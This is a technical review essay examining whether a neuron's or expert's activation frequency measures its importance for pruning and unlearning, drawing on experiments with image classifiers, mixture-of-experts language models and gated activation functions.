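A researcher can get the same advantage without ignoring strength. Multiplying I_abs by the length of the output vector cancels the constant, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* similarly multiplies variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a pruning criterion that rescaling does not change. These alternatives need the model's weights as well as its activations, but anyone pruning a model already has both.

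The advantage nearly disappears when a researcher compares two datasets. To remove a skill, Pochinkov and Schoots rank neurons by a ratio:

score = importance on the text to forget ÷ (importance on the text to retain + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If importance is I_abs, rescaling a neuron's activations by c multiplies both the numerator and the first term of the denominator by c. For example, a neuron with an I_abs of 0.12 on code and 0.01 on prose scores 11.88 when ε is 0.0001, and multiplying its activations by 10 raises the score only to 11.99. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* divides the difference between a neuron's average strength on two kinds of prompt by its standard deviation, which cancels c in much the same way. Rescaling is therefore a problem mainly for rankings that use a single dataset, as in ordinary pruning.

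The scales in real networks are also unlikely to be completely arbitrary, because many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights. Among the rescalings of a given neuron, that sum is smallest when the input weights and the output vector have the same length, so the penalty pushes neurons towards the same balance. The proof shows that a ranking by I_abs could be meaningless, but it doesn't show how misleading the ranking is for models trained in practice.

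The proof rules out rescaling as a source of error, but it doesn't show that activation probability measures importance. A measure that gave every neuron the same score would also be unaffected by any rescaling. Only experiments can show whether frequent firing predicts the effect of removing a neuron.

### The network-trimming experiments

Hu and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers are early evidence for pruning by frequency. In each round, they measured APoZ, removed the neurons that output zero most often, and retrained the smaller network from its existing weights. They found that a good threshold was one standard deviation above the layer's average APoZ. This threshold removes about 16% of the layer's neurons if the values follow a bell curve.

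The first experiment used LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Four rounds of pruning reduced one convolutional layer from 50 neurons to 24 and one fully connected layer from 500 to 252. This left the network with 3.85 times fewer parameters, and its accuracy fell from 99.31% to 99.26%.

Hu and colleagues then trimmed VGG-16, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. They cut the last convolutional layer from 512 neurons to 390 and the first fully connected layer from 4,096 to 1,513. After six rounds, the number of parameters had fallen by a factor of 2.59. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, rose from 88.44% to 89.79%.

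The results before retraining were much less consistent. The table gives accuracy for LeNet and top-5 accuracy for VGG-16. In later rounds, the "before" figure comes from a network that Hu and colleagues had retrained in earlier rounds.

| Experiment | Reduction in parameters | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, first round | 1.41-fold | 98.75% | 99.29% |
| LeNet, third round | 3.11-fold | 88.21% | 99.25% |
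| LeNet, fourth round | 3.85-fold | 96.75% | 99.26% |
| VGG-16, two layers, first round | 1.19-fold | 85.90% | 90.28% |
| VGG-16, two layers, sixth round | 2.59-fold | 89.07% | 89.79% |
| VGG-16, four groups of layers, first round | 1.25-fold | 46.65% | 89.58% |

In the last row, Hu and colleagues trimmed two groups of convolutional layers and both large fully connected layers at once. This removed only about a fifth of the parameters but nearly halved top-5 accuracy. They concluded that starting with a few layers and trimming gradually was better.

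### Why retraining weakens the evidence

If the argument from frequency is right, removing rarely firing neurons should barely change the network. Accuracy before retraining is a direct test of this, because retraining changes the remaining weights and other neurons can learn to do what the removed ones did. High accuracy after retraining shows that a smaller network can do the task, which might be true even if the removed neurons were important. Before retraining, accuracy fell to 46.65%, which suggests that the removed neurons, as a group, mattered a great deal.

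The comparison favours the trimmed networks because they had extra training and the original VGG-16 didn't. Hu and colleagues suggest that having fewer parameters may have reduced overfitting, but the extra training could also explain why the trimmed networks did better. Giving the original the same extra training would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiments also didn't include networks with the same number of neurons removed at random.

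Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, compared several ways of choosing which neurons, or filters, to remove, including APoZ, random choice and the total size of a filter's weights. They trained VGG-16 to an accuracy of about 69%, this time counting only the network's first guess. They then removed a fixed share of the filters from each convolutional layer, starting with the last layer and retraining briefly after each one. Finally, they retrained the whole network, usually on a tenth of the training data.

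| Filters removed | Data for final retraining | Random choice | APoZ | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | One tenth | 65.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| 50% | One tenth | 56.9% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 75% | One tenth | 41.5% | 42.2% | 43.6% |
| 50% | All | 67.01% | 67.06% | 67.59% |

Choosing filters by APoZ was never more than 0.7 percentage points better or worse than choosing them at random. Choosing by weight size gave slightly better results, so the choice of filters made some difference, but the share of zeros was little help in choosing them. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the network's "plasticity", its ability to adapt after losing filters.

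They also measured accuracy after pruning each layer but before retraining it. Random choice generally did no more damage than the other methods, except in the first four layers, where choosing by weight size did less damage. This is more direct evidence against APoZ than the results after retraining, although it measures the damage from pruning one layer at a time in a network that had already adapted to earlier cuts.

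Mittal and colleagues removed the same share of filters from every layer, so their comparison with random choice tested only whether APoZ can rank filters within a layer. Hu and colleagues also used APoZ to decide which layers to trim, and average APoZ differed greatly between layers. The comparison didn't test that use, so it doesn't show that APoZ is useless for trimming.

Later work on image networks, *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022), confirmed that the amount of retraining strongly affects performance, and found that random pruning did surprisingly well against carefully designed methods. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that retraining a pruned network gave results no better than training a network of the same shape from random weights, which would mean that the surviving neurons had no special value. *Dynamical Isometry*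 (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for filter pruning. Even if keeping trained weights does help, that wouldn't show that APoZ picks the right ones to keep.

Adaptation after pruning can also hide differences between methods in language models. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed two of every four consecutive weights in models of different sizes. They chose which weights to remove either by size alone, removing the smallest, or with Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by a statistic of the activations it acts on. They then adjusted the remaining weights so that each block of the model reproduced its original activations.

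When Wagner and colleagues pruned the 72-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen-2.5, average accuracy before this adaptation was 51.07% if they removed the smallest weights and 69.31% if they used Wanda. Afterward, it was 69.03% and 69.94%, so the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to less than one. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version, however, the gap was 3.5 points before and 3.8 after, so the choice of method can still matter after adaptation. The study pruned individual weights and did not test activation probability, but it shows that a poor method can look nearly as good as a better one after adaptation.

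When researchers remove whole neurons from a language model, retraining may recover only part of the lost accuracy. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* removed 30% of the feed-forward neurons from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, which cut its accuracy from 94.47% to 68.69%. Fine-tuning raised it to 80.59%, recovering a little under half of the loss. The paper also compared its method with two random selections before fine-tuning, and its method preserved more accuracy at every level of pruning. Comparing accuracy before retraining is a fairer test of a ranking than comparing it afterward, but this ranking used the strength of activations, not their frequency.

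Researchers have less reason to retrain a pruned model when they study unlearning, because they want the model to lose a skill and not recover it. Pochinkov and Schoots measured accuracy after each pruning step without retraining the model, and also removed neurons at random as a baseline.

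## Frequent weak firing and rare strong firing

Activation probability ignores how strongly a neuron fires, so as a measure of importance it relies heavily on the assumption that all firings matter about equally. That assumption fails when some neurons fire often but weakly and others fire rarely but strongly.

### Frequency, strength and output-vector length

On a token x, a ReLU neuron's contribution to its layer's output has length a(x)·L, where L is the length of its output vector. Averaged over a dataset of N tokens, this is

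average contribution = (1/N) · Σ a(x) · L

Only the n tokens on which the neuron fires add anything to the sum. Multiplying and dividing by n gives

average contribution = (n/N) × (Σ a(x) ÷ n) × L

A neuron's average contribution is the product of its activation probability, its strength when firing, and the length of its output vector. For the hypothetical neuron that fires after opening brackets, this is 0.01 × 6 × 2 = 0.12. Activation probability includes only the first factor, 0.01, and mean absolute activation, I_abs, includes the first two.

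Suppose two ReLU neurons have output vectors of length 1. Neuron A fires on 60% of tokens, always with an activation of 0.05. Neuron B fires on 0.2% of tokens, always with an activation of 8.

| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 0.6 | 0.002 | A, 300 to 1 |
| Mean absolute activation (I_abs) | 0.03 | 0.016 | A, 1.9 to 1 |
| Root mean square (I_rms) | 0.039 | 0.358 | B, 9 to 1 |
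| Standard deviation (I_std) | 0.024 | 0.357 | B, 15 to 1 |
| Strength when firing | 0.05 | 8 | B, 160 to 1 |

None of these measures uses the model's predictions, so none can show which neuron matters more. Suppose A lowers the loss by 0.001 each time it fires and B lowers it by 1. For a correct token with a probability of 0.900, losing A's contribution would reduce the probability to 0.899, and losing B's would reduce it to 0.33. Removing A raises the average loss by 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006, and removing B raises it by 0.002 × 1 = 0.002. B matters more than three times as much, but a researcher who pruned by activation probability or by I_abs would remove B first.

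A fires 300 times as often as B, so B matters more only if each of its firings has more than 300 times the effect of one of A's. B's activations are 160 times as strong. A would matter more if the effect of a firing were proportional to its strength, but B would matter far more if the effect were proportional to the square of the strength, because each of its firings would then have 25,600 times the effect of one of A's.

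In theory, the effect of removing a neuron should grow roughly with the square of its contribution, at least when the contribution is small. Removing a neuron amounts to shrinking its output vector to zero. If training has found the vector lengths that minimise the average loss, a slight change in length has almost no effect on that loss, because otherwise training could have lowered it by making the change. The part of the removal effect that is proportional to the contribution therefore averages out to about zero. The remaining part grows with the square of the contribution, so ranking neurons by I_rms times L should work better than ranking them by I_abs times L.

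This is only an approximation. Training doesn't reach an exact minimum, the test text may differ from the training text, and B's contribution may be too large for the approximation to hold. The loss can also be more sensitive to a change in one direction than to an equally large change in another.

### When average loss is the wrong yardstick

Average loss counts every token equally, so it can hide the importance of a rare function. Suppose a third neuron, C, fires on 1 token in 100,000 and lowers the loss by 5 each time. Removing C raises the average loss by only 0.00005, a twelfth of the increase from removing A. But on the tokens where C fires, removing it lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.006.

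Whether removing C matters depends on which tokens it affects. If C helps the model choose between two spellings of an uncommon surname, a researcher can probably remove it. If it helps the model copy a drug dose correctly or recognise a dangerous request, most people would keep C and give up A. Average loss on general text can't be used to distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would cause.

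It helps to measure the loss on text that often uses the function. If C fires on 2% of tokens in a collection of medical notes, instead of 0.001% in general text, and each firing still lowers the loss by 5, removing C raises the average loss on the notes by 0.1. The choice of text affects both the activation probability and the increase in loss used to check it, so a researcher who measures both on general text may not notice that removing C has removed an important function.

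### Pruning whole experts

The closest large-scale test of frequency against strength comes from mixture-of-experts models. The router in such a layer gives each expert that it picks a weight, called its gate value. The layer's output is the sum of the active experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate value:

h(x) = Σ g_k(x) · f_k(x)

Here g_k(x) is the gate value of expert k and f_k(x) is its output. The gate value is comparable to a neuron's activation, and the expert's output is comparable to a neuron's output vector, although an expert's output changes from token to token. An expert's usage frequency is the number of tokens for which the router picks it. Dividing this count by the total number of tokens gives the equivalent of activation probability.

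The practical reason for pruning experts is to save memory. Qwen3-30B uses only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer on each token, but a computer running it normally has to store them all. The router replaces a pruned expert with the next one on its list, whereas nothing replaces a pruned neuron.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, object that pruning by frequency treats all active experts as if they contributed equally. They start from the error that pruning causes. Suppose that expert j was active on a token and the router now uses expert i instead. Apart from a rescaling of the other experts, the layer's output changes by a vector whose length is at most

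g_j(x) · (‖f_j(x)‖ + ‖f_i(x)‖)

where ‖f‖ is the length of f. The replacement varies from token to token, so its output is hard to know in advance. Lasby and colleagues therefore score each expert by the part they can measure:

S_j = average of g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖ over the tokens on which expert j is active

The method, router-weighted expert activation pruning (REAP), removes the experts with the lowest scores. Of the three factors, REAP keeps strength and output length and drops frequency, which is the opposite of what activation probability does.

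REAP averages the length of an expert's weighted output only over the tokens on which the expert is active, because averaging over all tokens would multiply the score by the expert's frequency. Suppose one expert is active on 20% of tokens with an average length of 1, and another is active on 1% with an average length of 5. Averaged over all tokens, they score 0.2 and 0.05, so a researcher would prune the second. REAP gives them scores of 1 and 5, so the researcher would prune the first. Lasby and colleagues wanted to protect specialists like the second expert, which the router rarely picks but which contribute a lot when it does.

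With this choice, REAP limits the damage to each affected token but not the number of tokens affected. By the same reasoning about error, removing the first expert in the example changes the layer's output more in total, because it affects twenty times as many tokens. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile has to be tested by experiment.

Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with pruning by frequency and with an earlier score, expert activation norm (EAN), which sums the lengths of an expert's outputs over all the tokens on which it is active. EAN is therefore frequency times average output length, without the gate value. They chose which experts to prune using text from the same domain as each test, and didn't retrain the pruned models. The table gives average scores, in percent, on two sets of programming problems.

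| Model | Experts removed | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25% | 58.0 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
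| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

Pruning half of the experts by frequency nearly destroyed the two largest models' ability to write code. REAP lowered their coding scores by less than two percentage points. On Qwen3-30B, however, the three methods scored almost the same when they removed a quarter of the experts. On mathematics, frequency scored slightly higher than REAP even with half of the experts removed (86.5% against 85.7%).

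Most of the improvement came from adding strength to frequency rather than from removing frequency. At 50% pruning, switching from frequency to EAN helped more than switching from EAN to REAP in all four models. REAP both includes the gate value and averages instead of summing, so comparing it with EAN doesn't show which change helped. These results are strong evidence against using frequency alone, but weaker evidence for ignoring it entirely.

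The measured damage from pruning also depends on the test. With half of its experts pruned by frequency, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved about 1% of the programming problems but still answered 50.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 75.0% before pruning. Guessing accounts for some of those correct answers. Multiple-choice questions also require only one judgment each, whereas a single wrong token can ruin a program. Lasby and colleagues warn that multiple-choice accuracy and perplexity, a function of average loss, may not be good guides to the quality of the text a pruned model generates.

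### When frequency works for experts

Later comparisons also found frequency to be a poor guide to heavy pruning, but they show that it does carry information about which experts matter. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, included random pruning in their tests. When they removed a random quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B, the model solved none of the programming problems. When they removed the least-used quarter instead, it solved 61.4%, compared with 60.6% for the unpruned model and 59.8% for the model pruned with REAP.

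Ranking experts by frequency became much less reliable as pruning removed more of them. With 32 of the 128 experts left in each layer, Qwen3-30B solved 1.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, after pruning by frequency and 76.1% after pruning with REAP. The larger Qwen3-235B solved 93.2% with 64 experts chosen by frequency, but only 0.3% with 48. With 48 chosen by REAP, it solved 93.6%. The cut from 64 to 48 by frequency must have removed experts that the model needed, even though the router used them less often than the ones that stayed.

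Choosing which experts to remove by activation frequency can work worse than choosing at random. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues removed 2 of the 8 experts in each layer of Mixtral-8x7B, the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 47.6% to 9.0% with selection by frequency and to 20.2% with random selection.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, report equally mixed results. On mathematics with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, frequency beat REAP at both pruning levels, scoring 24.9% against 21.9% and 13.3% against 7.1%. With half of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B scored 29.4% on general knowledge and reasoning when the experts were chosen by frequency, 55.9% when chosen by REAP and 48.2% when chosen at random.

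All three studies removed half of the experts from Qwen3-30B and tested it on MATH-500, but their results are far apart.

| Study | Text used to choose the experts | Unpruned | Frequency | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasby and colleagues | Mathematics problems from a fine-tuning dataset | 87.2% | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | The model's own correct solutions, with its reasoning | 96.4% | 66.3% | 94.7% |
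| Wang and colleagues | 32 grade-school mathematics problems | 90.0% | 27.4% | 48.0% |

The studies also tested the models under different conditions. Lasby and colleagues, for example, turned off the model's extended reasoning. But the choice of text probably explains a good deal. Wang and colleagues used the same 32 grade-school problems to prune for both mathematics tests. The model they pruned by frequency scored 87.8% on grade-school problems, slightly above the unpruned model's 86.4%, and 27.4% on the harder competition problems. The experts needed for the harder problems were presumably seldom active on the easier ones. Accuracy on the harder problems also fell a great deal with REAP, so representative text is still needed when the measure includes strength.

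### Frequency as a weight

Wang and colleagues found a better use for frequency, as one part of a score that also takes account of redundancy. One of their methods chooses the set of experts that minimises

Σ wᵢ · ‖μᵢ − P(μᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over all the experts in a layer. The vector μᵢ is expert i's average output, and P(μᵢ) is the closest vector that a weighted sum of the kept experts' average outputs can produce. An expert therefore adds little to the sum if the kept experts can reproduce its average output, however large that output is. The weight wᵢ comes from the router, and Wang and colleagues use activation frequency by default. With this weight, dropping an expert adds a lot to the sum if the router uses it often and the kept experts can't reproduce its average output.

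With half of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, weighting by frequency raised this method's average score over all tasks from 46.1% to 57.1%. A second method, which chooses representative experts by comparing their output distributions, improved from 51.0% to 58.8%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same change shifted scores by less than one percentage point in either direction. Frequency thus helped one of the two models when used as a weight in a formula that already measures how large and how distinctive an expert's output is. This is consistent with frequency failing as a ranking on its own, because the formula supplies information that frequency leaves out.

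Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also choose experts as a set, looking for those that best reproduce the original layer's output on each token. With 32 experts per layer, Qwen3-30B scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using their method and 76.1% using REAP. REAP and frequency both score each expert separately, so they can keep two experts that do nearly the same thing. Similarly, you can't tell from a neuron's own activations whether another neuron nearly duplicates it.

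They then gave more weight to tokens that use rarely active experts, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues did. This improved results in five of six tests on Qwen3-235B, by up to 9 percentage points. On Qwen3-30B, it helped in three tests and hurt in three, and the largest loss was 4.9 points.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the methods minimise different sums. Wang and colleagues use a sum with one term per expert, so without weights a rare expert counts as much as a common one. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use a sum with one term per token, so common experts already count for more, and the extra weights partly cancel this. The best weighting seems to lie somewhere between ignoring frequency and being fully proportional to it, and it differs between models.

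### Rarity is not evidence of importance

REAP's success shows that some rarely used experts are important, but many rarely active units may do very little rather than specialize. In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in image generators. They wanted to find things that a generator has learned to draw but seldom does, such as a female doctor in response to the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They trained sparse autoencoders on the generator's activations and looked for features that were active in few images.

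They first tested the idea on artificial data where they knew how common each underlying factor was. They matched each autoencoder feature to a factor and compared how often the two were active. The rank correlation was about 0.991, so in this setting a low activation frequency reliably indicated that a feature stood for a rare factor.

In a real image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, the least frequent features mostly looked like noise. Sreelatha and colleagues gave a language model the images that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to name what the images had in common. They compared features chosen by low frequency with features chosen by distinctiveness, which measures how much the images that activate a feature differ in content from the average image. They also tried a combined score, distinctiveness × (1 − frequency), with both parts rescaled from 0 to 1.

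| How they chose the features | Features with no identifiable attribute | Average share of images showing the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest frequency | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| Highest distinctiveness | 10% | 25.7% |
| Combined score | 20% | 15.0% |

When a low-frequency feature had a recognisable meaning, the attribute it represented was rare, appearing in 8% of images on average. Frequency therefore measured rarity well, but most low-frequency features had no clear meaning. Sreelatha and colleagues suggest that these features may be dead or may respond to accidental low-level details.

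Sreelatha and colleagues used a single prompt for this comparison, and they judged the features by whether a language model could describe them, not by removing them. A feature without an obvious description can still affect the output. The result is a reason not to assume that a rarely firing unit has a hidden purpose, but it doesn't show that the unit is useless.

A feature can also be rare because the autoencoder has split a common concept across several features. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, Sreelatha and colleagues found one feature that responded mainly to the right eye in an image and another that responded mainly to the left. Both looked rare, although faces are common in pictures of doctors.

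In a language model, firing very rarely also limits how much a neuron can affect the average loss. A model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Suppose that a neuron fires on 1 token in 100,000, and that removing it makes the model guess at random on those tokens, where it had been nearly certain. The average loss rises by about 0.0001, less than a fifth of the increase from removing neuron A. The true effect could be larger if attention spreads the damage to later tokens or if the model becomes confidently wrong. Still, an extremely low activation probability is a fairly good reason to expect a small effect on average loss, though not on a specific function.

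Strength when firing is also hard to estimate for neurons that rarely fire. The least active neurons in T5-Base each fired only about four times in a sample, so any estimate of their strength depends on about four activations. One unusually strong activation could put such a neuron near the top of a ranking by strength. Requiring a minimum number of firings would reduce this problem, but it would also exclude the specialized neurons that fire least often.

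### Scores that combine the factors

The simplest way to fix activation probability is to multiply all three factors. For a ReLU neuron, the product is I_abs times the length of the output vector, which also removes the effect of rescaling the neuron's weights. Two scores from 2026 are based on this product, but each has complications.

In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it to look for neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. They average a neuron's activation over a set of inputs, multiply the neuron's output vector by that average, and take the length of the result. They then divide by the total for the layer, which doesn't change how neurons rank within the layer. To find safety neurons, they take the highest-scoring neurons on harmful requests and leave out any that also score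 highly on harmless ones.

For a ReLU neuron, their score equals the three-factor product. But the models they study have gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, so positive and negative values can cancel in the average. If a gated neuron has an activation of 8 on half of the tokens and −8 on the other half, its average activation and score are both zero, although it makes a large contribution on every token. Averaging absolute values would avoid this.

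Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, score sparse autoencoder features in order to choose training examples for a language model:

importance = average activation × length of output vector ÷ entropy when active

The entropy measures how evenly a feature's activation is spread over the tokens on which it is active, so a steady feature scores higher than an erratic one. Swift and Psounis include it because they expect steady signals to be easier for a model to learn. They describe the average activation as a compromise between frequency and strength, since a common, mild feature can score about the same as a rarer, stronger one. The third factor made no difference in their experiments because every output vector in the autoencoders they used has length 1.

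Swift and Psounis used the score to select 100 training examples, trained a small model on them, and combined its results on two evaluations into one number. The result was 4.18 with the entropy term, 3.68 without it and 2.77 for randomly chosen examples. This suggests the score is useful for choosing data, but the differences are small, and Swift and Psounis didn't test whether removing a high-scoring feature harms a model. A score that includes frequency can also still rank very common features first. The highest-scoring features seem to respond to common details of punctuation, such as the possessive "'s", although Swift and Psounis could not verify most of the feature descriptions.

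The product still ranks neuron A above neuron B by 1.9 to 1, because their output vectors are equally long, although removing B does 3.3 times as much harm. Replacing I_abs with I_rms puts B ahead by 9 to 1, and averaging only over active tokens, as REAP does, puts B ahead by 160 to 1. These two scores get the order right but exaggerate the gap. If the effects per firing had other values, either score could get the order wrong.

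Including the length of the output vector can also make a ranking worse. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, deactivated the ten highest-scoring neurons in GPT-2 large and measured the probability the model gave to the correct last token of a sentence. A lower probability means that the deactivated neurons were more important. The average probability was 0.007 when they scored neurons by the size of the activation alone, 0.396 when they multiplied the activation by the length of the output vector, and 0.987 when they used length alone.

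The test covered only ten sentences, so it is weak evidence against the product in general. It does show that a longer contribution isn't always more important. Length doesn't measure direction, and a long vector may point in a direction that hardly affects the next token. Kavuri and colleagues also ranked neurons from all 36 layers together. A contribution of a given length could matter less in a layer where the residual stream's vectors are longer, which would make length-based scores more trustworthy within a layer than across layers.

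## What counts as firing when negative activations do work

A ReLU neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to its layer's output, so zero is a natural boundary between firing and not firing. Some current models work this way. Nemotron-H-8B, a language model from Nvidia, squares the output of ReLU, which leaves every zero at zero. *BitSparse* (2026) found that an average of 92.73% of the model's feed-forward activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.76% in each of 256 batches of text.

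In models with SiLU or GELU, a neuron can change the output even when its activation is negative, so counting only activations above zero misses some of the tokens on which the neuron has an effect.

### Small negative activations

GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17, at an input near −0.75, and SiLU falls to about −0.28. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes that every negative input to SiLU gives a negative output. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts a multiple of its output vector. If the activation is −0.28 and the output vector has length 10, the neuron subtracts a vector of length 2.8. On another token, its activation might be 0.01, which adds a vector of length 0.1. Activation probability counts only the second token as firing, even though the neuron's contribution on the first is 28 times as large.

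Small negative activations can also add up to a large total. Suppose a GELU neuron has an activation of 3 on 5% of tokens and −0.15 on the other 95%. Its activation probability is 5%, but nearly half of its total absolute activation comes from tokens on which it doesn't fire. Negative activations carry information only if they vary, and here the neuron subtracts the same vector on all of those tokens, so they give later layers very little information.

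In some neurons, negative activations do vary. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) examined a neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU. They looked for pairs of tokens that the neuron separated widely despite their similar input vectors, such as the preposition "for" and the article "the". In eight of the ten most widely separated pairs, both inputs to GELU were negative, but one was much further below zero. GELU preserves part of this difference, turning −0.75 into −0.17 and −3 into −0.004. Activation probability counts both as not firing. Pythia is also one of the model families that Pochinkov and Schoots used to test I_freq.

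### Two ways to count a gated neuron

A gated neuron's activation is its gate value times a second value, and either can be negative. The table shows the four combinations for a SwiGLU neuron with inputs to the gate of 2 and −2 and second values of 3 and −3.

| Input to the gate | Second value | Gate value | Activation | Gate above zero? | Activation above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | Yes | Yes |
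| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | Yes | No |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 | No | Yes |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 | No | No |

The two counts disagree whenever the second value is negative. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts positive gate values, as Tang and colleagues do, to compare how many neurons two methods of generating answers activate in LLaMA. The definition of I_freq, applied literally, counts positive activations instead. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't have to choose, because the feed-forward neurons in their models have no gates.

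Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReLU² Wins* that a gated neuron adds nothing when its second value is zero, however large its gate value is. Liu and colleagues criticise methods that use just one of these values to decide which neurons to skip, because each is only part of the product and can rank the neurons in the wrong order.

### Flipping a neuron's sign

Counting positive activations has a more basic problem for gated neurons, which is that the sign of the activation is arbitrary. Let g be the weights that produce the input to the gate, u the weights that produce the second value, and v the output vector. The neuron's activation is

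a(x) = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

and it adds a(x)·v to the layer's output. Now reverse the sign of every number in u and v. The new activation is

SiLU(g·x) · (−u·x) = −a(x)

and the new contribution is

(−a(x)) · (−v) = a(x)·v

The neuron therefore adds exactly the same vector as before on every token. Gerstner and Schütze use this symmetry to simplify their classification of neurons. But the neuron now fires on exactly the tokens where its activation used to be negative. If the activation is never exactly zero, an activation probability of p becomes 1 − p, so a neuron that fired on 1% of tokens now fires on 99%, even though removing it has the same effect as before.

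Each neuron can be flipped separately, so someone who knew the activation probabilities could move any neuron from the bottom half of the ranking to the top half without changing the model's output. Flipping a neuron also changes the ratio between its activation probabilities on two datasets. A neuron that fires on 2% of code tokens and 1% of prose tokens has a ratio of 2, but after the flip it fires on 98% and 99%, for a ratio of about 0.99.

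Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes all of Pochinkov and Schoots's four statistics except activation probability (I_freq), whereas flipping the sign of its activations changes only I_freq. I_abs, I_rms and I_std stay the same under a sign flip because a and −a have the same size.

Penalties on large weights make some scales more likely than others, but they don't favor either version of a sign-flipped neuron, because a flip doesn't change the size of any weight. Models usually start from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive, and standard training methods treat the two versions identically. So a gated neuron is equally likely to end up with an activation probability of p or 1 − p.

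Counting positive gate values avoids this problem. Reversing the sign of g would change what the network computes, because SiLU(−z) equals SiLU(z) − z, not −SiLU(z). The sign of the gate value is therefore a real property of the neuron, but it is a useful test of activity only if negative gate values have little effect.

### Removing negative gate values

Kong and colleagues tested this by replacing negative inputs to the activation function with zero in selected neurons. In a gated model, this sets those neurons' negative gate values to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. If negative gate values were unimportant, the model should hardly have changed.

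They selected neurons by the distribution of these inputs over a sample of Wikipedia text. They rescaled each neuron's inputs to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then measured the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and a standard normal distribution. The neurons with the largest distances also tended to give very different outputs for similar input vectors. In models with GELU or SiLU, the unusual part of these distributions was mostly below zero, so the method tended to select neurons that were likely to use negative values.

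Kong and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they made the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. In the other, they made it to the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until perplexity rose as much as it had for the top 1%. This took about 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

They then gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in grammar and checked whether each model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

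| Model | Unchanged | Top 1% of neurons | Random 1% | Control matched for perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

Llama and Mistral lost most of their ability to choose the grammatical sentence, although only 1% of their neurons had changed and those neurons kept all their positive gate values. On eight tests of reasoning, general knowledge and reading, however, the matched control did more damage than changing the top 1%. It raised Llama's error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4. The negative gate values of ordinary neurons therefore matter too, but their effect is spread over many neurons, which explains why changing a random 1% did almost nothing.

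Kong and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the activation function's negative outputs instead of removing them. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2,277 tokens. This doesn't contradict the sign-flip proof, because the proof reverses the second value's weights and the output vector together, whereas the experiment reversed only some of the gate values.

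The rise to 2277 overstates how much the model normally gains from these values. Replacing −0.2 with 0.2 changes the gate value by twice as much as replacing it with zero, and it sends later layers a misleading signal as well as deleting a useful one. Removing the values is a fairer test. Doing so in the top 2% of neurons roughly doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, which is a much smaller effect but still a large one for such a small change.

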